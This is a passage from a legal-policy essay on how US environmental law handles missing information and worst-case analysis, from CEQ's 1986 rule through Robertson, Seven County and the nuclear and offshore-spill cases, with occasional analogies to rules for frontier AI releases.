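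Yost's count shows that few agencies had to defend a worst-case analysis in court, but it doesn't measure how much a defeat disrupted an agency's work. The herbicide rulings stopped spraying across whole regions, and Rosenbaum, who defended the rule, called such litigation "stunningly effective" at blocking the agencies' plans. Whether that counts against the rule depends on whether the agencies should have been spraying before they had assessed the danger.

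CEQ expected the new text to produce fewer lawsuits. Rosenbaum expected more, at least at first, because courts had already settled most of what the old rule meant and nobody knew what "credible scientific evidence" would mean. He cited an industry lawyer who thought business would be better off if CEQ left the old rule alone and let it become settled law.

### Was there no evidence?

CEQ's example of a harm without evidence was the cancer risk in the Ninth Circuit's 1984 herbicide ruling. Fogleman replies that CEQ misread the case. The trial judge had heard expert witnesses and found that part of the credible scientific community believed the herbicides might start a cancer at any dose, so the experts disagreed rather than lacked evidence. Another commenter told CEQ that no appeals court had required a worst-case analysis without some scientific basis. CEQ did not contest this. It replied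 that people had asked it to consider how future courts might interpret the decisions, but that it had amended the rule because the technique itself was flawed.

Masterman, like CEQ, reads the ruling as telling the bureau to analyse the worst case whether or not credible data supported it, and to discuss its likelihood afterwards. A later court could have applied that reasoning to a case with much weaker evidence. She also warned that officials might justifiably give little weight to guesswork, so requiring worst-case analysis would reduce the influence of environmental concerns. The BLM's later experience in Oregon suggests otherwise, because it kept aerial spraying away from homes partly because of its worst-case figures.

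Rosenbaum accepted that the evidence for a harm is sometimes too thin to be worth discussing, but denied that a lack of evidence always justifies silence. He imagined a traveller to Chicago who cannot get a weather forecast. The traveller has no scientific evidence that it will rain, but would be sensible to consider packing an umbrella. This example is a little too easy, since everyone knows that it sometimes rains in Chicago. In his harder example, a proposed power line will expose many people to a form of radiation whose health effects nobody has studied, though related forms are known to be harmful. Research would take years and cost millions of dollars. He argued that a prudent official might describe a possible harm in words, without numbers, and consider monitoring people's health once the line was built.

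CEQ also thought that the worst-case rule conflicted with the rule of reason, because the worst imaginable outcome may not be foreseeable. Fogleman answers that the courts had applied the rule of reason to worst cases all along, as the Fifth Circuit did in the Galveston case. Commenters suggested that CEQ keep the existing text and add the rule of reason to it. CEQ added the rule of reason but also removed the worst-case requirement.

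### The two texts compared

Section 1502.22 kept its title and its requirement that agencies obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant. Most of the changes concerned what an agency had to do when it could not obtain that information.

| Subject | 1978 text | 1986 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Significant adverse effects | "Reasonably foreseeable" significant adverse effects |
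| Disclosure | State that information is missing or that scientific uncertainty exists | State that information is missing |
| Research | Obtain essential information unless the cost is exorbitant | The same |
| Gaps that require further analysis | Essential information at exorbitant cost; important information with no known way to obtain it | Any information relevant to a foreseeable significant harm, if the cost is exorbitant or there is no known way to obtain it |
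| Need for the project against risk | Weigh them before completing the EIS | No duty at this stage |
| Content of the analysis | A worst case | A four-part account of the gap and the evidence |
| Probability | Indicate how probable or improbable the worst case is | Optional |

The four-part account had to contain:

1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
2. an explanation of why it mattered for evaluating the foreseeable harm;
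3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using "theoretical approaches or research methods generally accepted in the scientific community".

In CEQ's old example of the cooling-water intake, if nobody could count the young fish, the 1986 rule would require the agency to say so and explain why the number mattered to the adult stock. The agency would also summarise what biologists had learned from similar intakes and estimate the damage with an accepted method, perhaps a population model. It would discuss the loss of the whole fishery only if credible evidence supported the possibility.

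The new text was stricter in one respect. It closed the loophole for missing facts that were important but not essential and too expensive to obtain. Agencies now had to give the same four-part account whether a fact was too expensive to obtain or there was no known method of obtaining it.

The final rule was also stricter than the 1985 proposal, which had asked only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information that was important in the agency's own judgment. Commenters objected that agencies had been reluctant to look for information and that the original standard was deliberately high. CEQ restored the exorbitant-cost test and deleted the phrase "in its judgment", though it said that agencies kept their discretion over how far to investigate. It counted delay and staff time as costs, but did not want agencies to compare the price of the information with the severity of the possible harm.

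The final rule replaced the 1985 proposal's requirement to evaluate the evidence with a requirement to evaluate the harm itself, so an agency could not comply merely by criticising other people's studies. It also had to report "responsible opposing views" that rested on accepted methods, even when it disagreed with them.

CEQ dropped the weighing of need against risk because it thought officials would do this better at the end of the process, once they had the completed EIS and the public's comments. They would then report the result in the record of decision. The old text had not expressly required agencies to publish the weighing, so the public may have lost little. But the change removed an early point at which officials had to ask whether the project was worth pursuing without the missing facts. CEQ replied that officials could still withdraw a proposal at any time.

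Dropping the requirement to state probability is harder to justify. CEQ made the statement optional and encouraged agencies to include it when the data were "relatively reliable" and it would put the analysis in perspective. The 1978 rule had asked only for an indication of probability, which an agency could give in words, so agencies did not have to invent a figure that might mislead. Readers who learn of a possible catastrophe without any idea of its likelihood cannot weigh it and may be more alarmed than the evidence warrants. Leaving the statement out can therefore make an analysis more sensational, although CEQ had called its new approach "less sensational".

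### What credible evidence was for

The 1986 rule still required agencies to consider improbable catastrophes. It defined "reasonably foreseeable" impacts to include them if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, avoided "pure conjecture" and stayed within the rule of reason. In 1985, CEQ had argued that its approach would do more than the worst-case rule to prevent disasters like the one at Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in December 1984. CEQ reasoned that agencies would concentrate on the dangers of most concern to the public.

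CEQ changed its mind about how the evidence standard should work. In the 1985 proposal, it called scientific credibility the "threshold" that would trigger the new duties. Under that approach, an agency that found no credible evidence of a harm might have had no duty to mention it. One commenter argued that missing information was the trigger, and that credibility was a standard for the analysis that followed. CEQ replied in the Federal Register, "This comment is correct," and rejected another commenter's request to make credibility the threshold in the regulation.

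On this interpretation, an agency with no credible evidence about a harm must still disclose the gap and explain why it matters. The credibility requirement limits only what the agency may include in the rest of its account. But the rule's wording partly undermines this distinction, because the duties apply to reasonably foreseeable harms, and an improbable catastrophe counts as foreseeable only if credible evidence supports the analysis. An agency could therefore argue that a catastrophe without such evidence is not foreseeable, and that it need not disclose the gap. CEQ's reply to the commenter counts against this argument, but the rule's text does not exclude it.

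Fogleman finds the rule circular for a related reason. It applies when an agency lacks the information to evaluate a harm, but it requires the agency to evaluate the harm from the information it has. Her objection is too strong where the evidence is partial, because biologists who cannot count larvae at one intake may know a good deal about other intakes. Her objection has more force when hardly anything is known.

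The 1986 rule also left agencies largely to decide which evidence was credible. CEQ declined to define "credible scientific evidence" narrowly and offered a dictionary's definition of "credible" as "capable of being believed". The EPA had asked CEQ to make agencies investigate the available evidence and explain how they chose what to include, but CEQ did not do so. Fogleman feared that agencies would find it hard to accept evidence against their own projects. Rosenbaum predicted that judges would treat an agency's choice of evidence as a question for experts and rarely overrule it, whereas the Ninth Circuit had examined the scientific evidence itself. He also asked when a failure to find direct evidence of harm would count as credible evidence that there was no harm.

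CEQ promised guidance with hypothetical examples and said it would monitor how agencies used the rule. By then it had fewer than ten support staff, down from more than seventy in the early 1970s.

### A new hazard with no accepted method

Rosenbaum's power line is a good test of the new rule because nobody has studied the radiation it will emit. The 1978 text would have required a worst-case analysis if the missing research was essential to the agency's decision and exorbitantly expensive. The agency would have had to describe the possible illness, say how likely it seemed and weigh that risk against the need for the line.

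Under the 1986 text, the agency could easily write the first two parts of the account. For the third, it could report studies of related kinds of radiation if it considered them relevant. The fourth calls for an accepted method, and the result depends on how broadly one reads that phrase. CEQ expected that literature searches and peer review would often qualify, so the agency might search the literature, find nothing on this form of radiation and report that it had no basis for predicting harm. A broader reading would count reasoning from similar hazards as an accepted theoretical approach. Rosenbaum noted that if credible evidence included an expert's thinly supported opinion, the new rule would come close to the old one.

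A frontier AI model could pose the same difficulty, because a new ability may appear before researchers agree on how to test for it. A rule copied from the 1986 text would still require essential tests that are known and affordable. Where no accepted test exists, the developer could comply with a short account of what it does not know and why that matters, and might have little to say about the harm itself. It would also have less reason to invent a test, because it would no longer have to publish a worst case when it lacked one.

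## Robertson v. Methow Valley and what courts can enforce

CEQ's repeal left open whether judges could still demand a worst-case analysis under NEPA itself. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit held that they could. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), and judges still cite Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion when discussing the limits of what NEPA requires.

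### A ski resort and a deer herd

Sandy Butte is a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. It overlooks the Methow Valley, which had few residents at the time. In 1978 the company Methow Recreation applied to run a ski resort on about 3,900 acres of the mountain and 1,165 acres it had acquired next to the forest. The Forest Service wrote an EIS of almost 150 pages that compared five levels of development, from none to a resort for 10,500 skiers at a time. In July 1984 it decided to issue a permit for the second-largest option, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers. Construction would need a further environmental analysis and the agency's approval of a master plan.

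The state's largest migratory deer herd spent the winter in the valley and migrated through it. The Forest Service expected the ski hill itself to have only a minor effect on the deer. The larger threat was the homes and businesses that the resort would encourage on private land. Including this development, the Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%, while the Washington Department of Game thought the loss could exceed 50%. For a herd of 30,000, roughly the department's count, those estimates mean losing 4,500 deer or more than 15,000. Neither agency could establish which estimate was right, because nobody knew which private land the owners would develop.

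Most of the remedies were also outside the Forest Service's control. It could route lifts and roads away from wildlife, but only Okanogan County could rezone the deer's winter range, and a state or local body might have to buy land along the migration routes. Likewise, unless the county restricted wood stoves and fireplaces in new buildings, their smoke would breach state air quality standards. The EIS listed many such measures but left the details to later stages of planning.

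Four organisations sued. A magistrate upheld the EIS, finding that it offered more than a list of mitigation measures, though "not much more". He also held that the Forest Service had the information it needed and so did not have to prepare a worst-case analysis. The Ninth Circuit disagreed on both points. It held that the Forest Service could not call the effect on the deer minor by relying on measures that nobody had developed or assessed. The agency also had to develop the necessary air-quality measures before granting the permit. If it could not get enough information to estimate the deer losses, it had to describe the worst case. CEQ had repealed that requirement a year earlier, but the judges thought the repeal made no difference because the rule had only codified what earlier NEPA cases required.

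### Mitigation: a duty to discuss

The Supreme Court agreed that an EIS must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail. Stevens explained that readers cannot judge how serious a harm is without knowing how far it can be reduced. A harm that trivial public spending would fix is less serious than one that vast spending would only reduce.

But he held that NEPA does not require an agency to adopt a mitigation plan, or even to have a finished one. It would make little sense, he wrote, to stop the Forest Service from acting until the county and the state had decided what to do on land they controlled. He also reasoned more generally that NEPA prescribes a process and leaves the result to the agency. The environmental groups had not really contested this. In a brief from the litigation, which included a companion case, the Justice Department (1988) quoted its opponents as accepting that "how, or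 even whether, to mitigate is solely the agency's" choice. In practice, the parties disagreed about how complete a plan the EIS had to contain.

Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the Forest Service had followed the procedure, he explained, it could lawfully decide that the benefits of skiing justified the permit despite the loss of 15%, 50% "or even 100 percent" of the deer herd.

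### Worst-case analysis: CEQ's own device

The Court first found nothing in the statute that required agencies to address uncertainty through a worst-case analysis. It then rejected the Ninth Circuit's account of the earlier cases. The decisions the Ninth Circuit cited all traced back to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the Galveston Bay terminal. That ruling had drawn only one principle from earlier case law, that an EIS must consider how probable its predicted effects are. Before 1978, courts had required agencies to describe effects despite serious uncertainty, as in the reactor case, but had not told them to do so by describing the worst case, a method that CEQ introduced.

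CEQ could therefore change the rule if it had a good reason. The Court accepted as sufficient the criticism that CEQ had cited, chiefly that a worst case has no natural limit and that there is no accepted method for preparing one. Stevens quoted these complaints but did not discuss Fogleman's and Rosenbaum's replies to them. He did not need to, because the issue was whether CEQ had acted on a considered basis, and a court can find that it had without agreeing with the policy.

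The Court also did not find the old rule unlawful. Stevens wrote that it "may well have expressed a permissible application of NEPA". CEQ could have kept the worst-case requirement in 1986, and a later council could have restored it if it gave good reasons of its own.

In a brief for an environmental group, Yost, CEQ's former general counsel, and a colleague argued that the old requirement still applied to this case. They said the new rule covered only statements begun after it took effect in May 1986, and the Forest Service had finished its EIS in 1984. The Court replied that the EIS was still "in progress" because it needed some revision, and that an agency with a statement in progress could choose the new rule. The result is awkward because the agency gained the choice of a less demanding rule by losing part of its case.

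The dispute was also a poor test of what a worst-case analysis could add, because the EIS already summarised the state's estimate that the herd might fall by half. A worst-case analysis could have explained what pattern of building would cause such a loss and how likely it was, but it would not have revealed a new danger.

### Why the Court expected procedure to matter

Stevens thought NEPA's procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". Officials who have to study a harm before they commit resources are less likely to discover it too late. They also come under pressure from the environmental policy that Congress declared in the act. Publication lets outsiders challenge the agency's view, as the Department of Game did with its own estimate of the deer losses. It also gives other public bodies enough warning to act, which mattered here because the county and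 the state had most of the power to protect the herd.

For these claims he relied on earlier cases, statements by senators and a book by Lynton Caldwell, who had pressed for the impact statement in 1969. He cited no study of how agencies had made decisions in practice. The ski resort case gives his prediction some support. The regional forester told his staff to identify and carry out mitigation measures, and after the EIS appeared, the Forest Service signed a mitigation agreement with the county, a state department and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed the agreement as vague and said it gave no assurance that anyone would achieve its aims. The Forest Service still approved the second-largest resort on the list. The procedure may have improved the terms of the permit without changing the decision to issue it.

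### Statutes that limit the decision

A procedural duty specifies what an agency must study, consider and publish. A court can enforce it by finding the study inadequate and ordering the agency to do more work, but cannot reject a project for being too harmful. Under a substantive duty, the court can review whether the decision itself is lawful.

In a footnote, Stevens gave two examples of substantive duties. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires each federal agency to "insure" that its actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of an endangered or threatened species. Under the Department of Transportation Act, the government can approve a transport project that uses public parks, wildlife refuges or historic sites only if it has no "prudent and feasible" alternative and has done all possible planning to minimise the harm. Neither statute protected the Methow deer. The EIS had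 concluded that the resort would affect no endangered or threatened species.

An AI law could follow any of these models. Under a purely procedural law, a developer could predict serious harm in a published assessment and release the model the next day. A law based on the Endangered Species Act would forbid the release unless the developer had ensured that a specified harm was unlikely. A law modeled on the transport statute could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights if restricted access was a prudent and feasible alternative. A legislature could also require developers to adopt feasible safeguards, much as California's counterpart to NEPA requires public agencies to adopt feasible mitigation.

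Missing information matters more under a substantive duty. Suppose a statute had barred the Forest Service from approving any project that would destroy more than a quarter of a deer herd. With estimates of 15% and more than 50%, the agency could not have applied the limit without a rule for choosing between them. The Endangered Species Act partly supplies such a rule with the word "insure", which puts the burden on the agency to satisfy itself that the harm is unlikely. An AI law that banned releases above a certain level of risk would also have to say who bears that burden when nobody can measure the risk.

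### What Congress wrote into the act in 2023

Congress amended NEPA in June 2023. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA) Amendments to NEPA*, the changes draw on CEQ's regulations, court decisions and the experience of federal agencies. Two of the changes deal with missing information.

NEPA requires a full EIS only for an action with a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect". If the significance of an effect is unknown, the agency now starts with a shorter environmental assessment, which has a limit of 75 pages and a deadline of one year. That assessment may lead to a full EIS.

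The other change limits the research an agency must do when choosing the level of review. The agency need do new research only if it is "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and its cost and time are "not unreasonable". The first phrase comes from CEQ's 1978 rule, but the statute makes it easier for an agency to decline research because of its cost, which need only be unreasonable rather than exorbitant. The text does not expressly apply this limit to the contents of a full EIS. Congress also left both the worst-case analysis and the four-part account of 1986 out of the statute.

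Congress did not define "reasonably foreseeable". CEQ's 1986 rule had defined the phrase to include improbable catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The statute leaves agencies and courts to decide whether the phrase still includes them.

The amendments also gave project sponsors a new right to sue. If an agency misses its deadline, the sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away.

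### Seven County and the defective statement

Courts had habitually halted projects whose EIS was inadequate, which gave opponents strong leverage. The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) considerably reduced that leverage.

The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Its EIS ran to more than 3,600 pages, although Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the main report was only 600 pages and the rest was appendices and replies to comments. The Board studied the railway's own effects in detail, and it mentioned the extra drilling in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast but did not analyse them fully. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found this inadequate and overturned the approval. All eight Supreme Court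 justices who took part voted to reverse the D.C. Circuit's decision.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on the length, detail and scope of an EIS, and should not interfere as long as the agency's choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency also need not study the effects of a separate project, such as an oil well, even if it can foresee that its own project will lead to the other. Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on a narrower ground. They thought the Board had no legal power to reject a railway because of what oil companies might do with the cargo, so it did not have to analyse harm it could not prevent.

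Citing *Robertson*, Kavanaugh gave homes built next to a ski resort as an example of a grey area, where he said a court should accept any reasonable line an agency draws. The Forest Service could now argue that the private development around Sandy Butte was a separate project outside its control. If a court accepted this, the EIS could leave out nearly all the expected loss of deer. The county and the state would then not receive the warning that Stevens had counted among the benefits of publication.

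An AI law that copied this approach and required a developer to assess only "the project at hand" would let the developer argue that whatever users do with a model, or other companies build from it, is someone else's project. Sotomayor's test would weaken that argument, at least for a model the developer can monitor and switch off, because the developer could prevent some of the harm.

Kavanaugh's opinion also changed what happens when an EIS is inadequate. A court need not overturn the approval unless it has some reason to think a fuller statement might lead the agency to reject the project. In the 1980s, judges in Oregon banned herbicide spraying until the agencies had analysed the worst case. A judge who found a similar gap today could leave the approval in place.

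This test is particularly hard to apply to missing information. Opponents would have to give a judge some reason to think that an analysis nobody has written might have changed the agency's mind. They may succeed when officials were visibly undecided, since the standard is only "might". But an agency that firmly supports its project can say that nothing in a longer statement would have mattered, and this is harder to disprove when little is known about the harm.

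A July 2026 decision by the D.C. Circuit suggests how lower courts are applying the new approach. In *Save the Sound, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, an environmental group and a town challenged the approval of a longer runway and a new terminal at a small Connecticut airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left planned taxiway upgrades out of its review, although the airport had projected that they would significantly affect nearby water or wetlands. The court accepted the omission because the airport did not expect to seek final approval for the upgrades within five years. It also let the FAA discount some possibilities the challengers raised because the agency thought them unlikely. Under the 1978 rule, the Ninth Circuit had refused to let an agency skip the worst case for that reason when important information was missing.

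### How the CEQ rules disappeared

In *Robertson*, decided in 1989, the Supreme Court treated CEQ's regulations as binding. A month later, CEQ's chairman, Alan Hill, asked a Senate subcommittee to give CEQ clear authority to regulate. He warned that its rules rested solely on an executive order, and that such orders "are always subject to challenge". The chairman of the Sierra Club, an environmental group and a party in *Robertson*, made the same request, but Congress did not act on it.

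The challenge came 35 years later, in 2024, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit concluded in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that CEQ had no power to issue binding regulations. The D.C. Circuit later described that part of the opinion as dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind other judges. The question soon lost its practical importance because President Trump revoked the 1977 order on 20 January 2025, and CEQ published an interim rule in February removing its regulations. The removal took effect 45 days later.

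The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) received about 108,000 submissions on the removal, most of them form letters, and none changed the outcome. Some commenters argued that Congress had accepted CEQ's authority by writing parts of the regulations into the 2023 amendments and by referring to the regulations in many other laws. CEQ answered that Congress had passed all those laws while the order was in force. It also pointed out that Congress knew how to grant rulemaking power expressly, since it had once given CEQ that power for running a small management fund.

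In 1986, CEQ had to explain why worst-case analysis was a bad idea, and it consulted the public for more than a year about that single provision. In 2025, it expressly declined to reconsider the merits of any of its rules. It said it had no authority to keep them without the order, so it removed the rule on missing information along with the rest without having to find fault with it.

CEQ lists new agency procedures from June and July 2025, including those of the departments of Energy, Defense, the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Transportation. With no common rule, each agency can decide, within the limits of the statute, how to treat missing information. Many of the new procedures are in handbooks, manuals and internal orders, which an agency can usually revise more easily than a regulation.

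### Where to put the duty

The provisions that Congress wrote into NEPA have survived, and those that only CEQ wrote have not.

| Provision on uncertain effects | Source | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the worst case | CEQ regulation, 1978 | Repealed in 1986 |
| Obtain essential information if the cost allows | CEQ regulation, 1978 | Removed in 2025 |
| Give a four-part account of missing information | CEQ regulation, 1986 | Removed in 2025 |
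| Discuss reasonably foreseeable effects | Statute, 2023 | In force |
| Write a short assessment if significance is unknown | Statute, 2023 | In force |
| Limit new research when choosing the level of review | Statute, 2023 | In force |

A legislature that wants AI developers to describe what they don't know should therefore put that duty in the statute and expressly authorize a named regulator to fill in the details. The details will need frequent revision. Tests for a model's dangerous abilities can become outdated within months, and a statute that prescribed them would soon require the wrong ones. The duty to report an important gap in knowledge, and to say how bad the consequences could be, does not depend on any particular test.

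The statute should also specify what happens if a developer fails to comply. NEPA does little to address this, which left the Supreme Court free to decide in 2025 that an inadequate impact statement need not undo an approval. If legislators want a missing assessment to delay a release, they will have to write that into the statute.

Statutes can change as well. On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill to speed up federal permits (Jones, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, 2026). The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November. The bill sets new limits on how long lawsuits can last and on the scope and length of NEPA reviews (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, warned that it would cut the time for suing over a project from five years to 150 days (Inquisitr, *House votes 213-210 to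 advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill*, 2026). The House approved the bill by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December and sent it to President Trump (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026).

That permitting bill went from introduction to final passage in about two months, slightly less time than CEQ's regulations lasted after the President revoked the order behind them. A statute can therefore change as quickly as a regulation, but many more people have to agree to the change, since the bill needed majorities in both chambers and the CEQ rules ended after one President's signature.

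## Worst-case analysis after the repeal: reactors, oil wells and chemical plants

When CEQ repealed the worst-case rule in 1986, it promised that agencies would still have to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The promise mattered most for nuclear plants and offshore oil wells, where a disaster is improbable but could be enormous.

### A terrorist attack on stored nuclear fuel

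In December 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a licence to store used reactor fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets.

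Judge Thomas, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), rejected all four of the NRC's reasons. He found it hard to see how an attack could be too speculative to study when the NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review against the same threat. Since 1977 the NRC had also required nuclear plants to prepare for a "design basis threat", a hypothetical attack by a set number of people with specified training, weapons and tactics. The NRC could therefore study how an attack might unfold and how much radiation it might release, even without knowing the exact probability.

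Thomas agreed that NEPA no longer required a worst-case analysis, but he said the group had not asked for one. It wanted to know the range of likely effects if an attack took place, which need not include the most extreme outcome imaginable. CEQ had recommended something similar in 1981, when it told agencies to describe a spectrum of events alongside the worst case, so part of the old practice survived in the Ninth Circuit.

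The NRC then wrote a supplementary assessment of attacks it considered plausible, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. It projected a dose to the nearest resident of less than 5 rem, the annual limit for American nuclear workers. It again found no significant impact and so did not prepare a full EIS. Mothers for Peace objected that the NRC had left out credible attacks with worse effects, but the NRC would not disclose its scenarios, even in a closed hearing. *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas 2011) upheld the refusal, so the group could not check which attacks the NRC had left out. NEPA still required the agency to consider a harm even where the law on official secrets excused it from publishing the details.

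Other agencies in the western states also had to consider terrorism. The Ninth Circuit (2012) accepted the Energy Department's review of a possible attack on a high-containment biology laboratory at Livermore, California. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the court also accepted the Navy's review of a possible attack on its four-block redevelopment in San Diego.

### Who is responsible for a criminal's act?

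The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, reached the opposite conclusion. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing its licence for 20 years. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Roth (2009) held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision. An attack would require a terrorist's crime and a failure by the agencies that protect American airspace, which the NRC does not control. Roth compared the NRC to fertiliser manufacturers, whom courts had refused to hold responsible for the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995.

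Thomas asked whether an attack was too remote and speculative to consider, while Roth asked whether the law should treat the NRC's decision as the cause of an attack. Under Roth's test, an agency may ignore even a fairly likely crime if other people would commit it and other agencies are supposed to prevent it. In an AI statute, this test would let a release assessment leave out what criminals do with a model, much as the *Seven County* approach would.

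Roth also noted that the cases differed, since Diablo Canyon was adding a new facility and Oyster Creek was keeping an old one. Her second ground was the NRC's 1996 conclusion that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe accident inside a plant, which the agency had already studied. New Jersey offered no evidence that an aircraft would do worse. This approach is useful for unpredictable causes, because an agency that knows the upper limit of the consequences can assess them without guessing who might attack or how. But it fails if the new cause can do more damage than the accident the agency has studied.

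### Probability and consequences together

In 2012 the D.C. Circuit considered what an agency must do after it has found a catastrophe unlikely. Used fuel sits in deep pools at reactor sites because the United States has no permanent repository for it. In 2010 the NRC decided that plants could safely keep fuel on site for 60 years, rather than 30, after their licences expired. It found a fire in a fuel pool so unlikely that it did not examine the consequences.

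The D.C. Circuit (2012) overturned the decision, holding that an agency must examine both the probability of a harm and its consequences unless the probability is effectively zero. A probability above zero does not automatically require a full EIS, because the expected harm may still be small. But the agency must put "the weights on both sides of the scale" before it can reach that conclusion. The ruling leaves little room for a probability threshold like the one CEQ proposed in 1983.

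The court found a different mistake in the NRC's treatment of leaks. The NRC had reasoned that earlier leaks from the pools had done negligible harm to health. The judges replied that those leaks might have been harmless because of their location or luck, and revealed little about another 30 years of storage. The NRC had also failed to consider what would happen if the government never built a repository.

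The NRC responded with an EIS covering all reactor sites. The agency relied partly on estimates from two locations, with 300 and 860 people per square mile, and conceded that an accident could do more harm where more people lived nearby. Its earthquake data covered about 70% of reactor sites, and it admitted that some of its values were not worst-case. The D.C. Circuit upheld the statement anyway in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), because it was thorough and the risks were essentially common to all plants. The three-judge panel included Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's *Seven County* opinion.

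In these cases, judges could make an agency analyse a catastrophe it had dismissed, but they did not make it analyse the most severe version. The NRC, for example, acknowledged that the effects would be "catastrophic" if society stopped looking after the stored fuel. It called that outcome remote and assumed for the rest of its analysis that someone would always maintain the sites. The court accepted the assumption as reasonable and necessary.

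### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989, while the Supreme Court was considering *Robertson*, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled more than ten million gallons of crude oil. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, Tutchton (1989) cites Exxon's statement that tankers had made about 9,000 successful passages through the sound before the spill.

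That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a clean record can rule out a high risk but cannot show that a catastrophe is rare enough to ignore. If the true chance of a major spill had been 1 in 3,000 per passage, a run of 9,000 passages without one would still have happened about 5% of the time. The port had opened in 1977 and averaged roughly 750 passages a year, so that chance would have meant a major spill about every four years.

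Alyeska, the consortium that ran the oil terminal, had a 1987 contingency plan with a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, or 8.4 million gallons, which it called highly unlikely. The scenario was fairly close to the actual spill, but Alyeska was not prepared to respond as planned. Its response barge was out of service, and its crews took far longer to reach the tanker than the five hours the plan allowed.

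Tutchton argues that the accident shows why worst-case analysis is necessary. It shows that an improbable event can happen, but he offers no evidence that the 1978 rule would have prevented it. The rule never applied to the decision that opened the tanker route, because the government finished the EIS for the Alaska pipeline in 1972 and Congress authorised the pipeline in 1973. The accident was also not the worst case, since the tanker lost only about a fifth of its cargo.

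### The Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on BP's Macondo well, in almost 5,000 feet of water. Eleven people died, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* explains that the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had conducted environmental reviews at every stage of offshore development.

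After the spill, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) examined those reviews in its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010). The report described the assumptions in each review but did not judge whether any review was legally adequate.

In 2000, in a general study of deepwater drilling, the MMS estimated that stopping a blowout, an uncontrolled flow from a well, could take up to 120 days. It recommended more research on the consequences, but called an accidental release on the seabed very unlikely and decided that no missing study was critical enough to delay drilling. Two impact statements in April 2007, one for the national leasing programme and one for leases in the Gulf, concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before it reached the shore and would have a minimal effect on wildlife.

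The Gulf statement considered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels. It called large spills "low-probability events", but elsewhere put the chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more at 69% to 86% over 40 years. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a spill may be unlikely at any one well but likely across thousands of wells. A reader who saw only the first description would have had a poor idea of the programme's overall risk.

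BP had given the regulator much larger numbers in its exploration plan, which put the worst-case spill at 162,000 barrels a day and stated that the company could respond to one of 300,000 barrels a day. At the worst-case rate, a well would pass the 10,000-barrel mark in about an hour and a half and release about 19 million barrels over the 120 days that the MMS had allowed for stopping a blowout. That total is too high for a forecast, because the flow usually falls as reservoir pressure drops, but the MMS could have calculated it before the accident. Government scientists later estimated that Macondo released about 4.9 million barrels.

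BP's worst-case figures never reached the environmental documents because different staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) handled spill response and environmental review. One office compared BP's worst case with the company's clean-up equipment, while the environmental reviewers relied on the earlier impact statements. The MMS also wrote no new assessment for the well, because it approved the exploration plan and drilling permits under categorical exclusions dating from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was widespread. Federal law gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

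### What "reasonably foreseeable" left out

According to CEQ, the MMS had not considered a catastrophic spill reasonably foreseeable because none had happened in the American waters it regulated. Its statistics covered spills in those waters since 1964, so they excluded Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the Gulf of Mexico that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. The Gulf impact statement did mention Ixtoc when describing how oil harms turtles, birds and fish, so the MMS used the accident as evidence of a blowout's effects but not of its likelihood.

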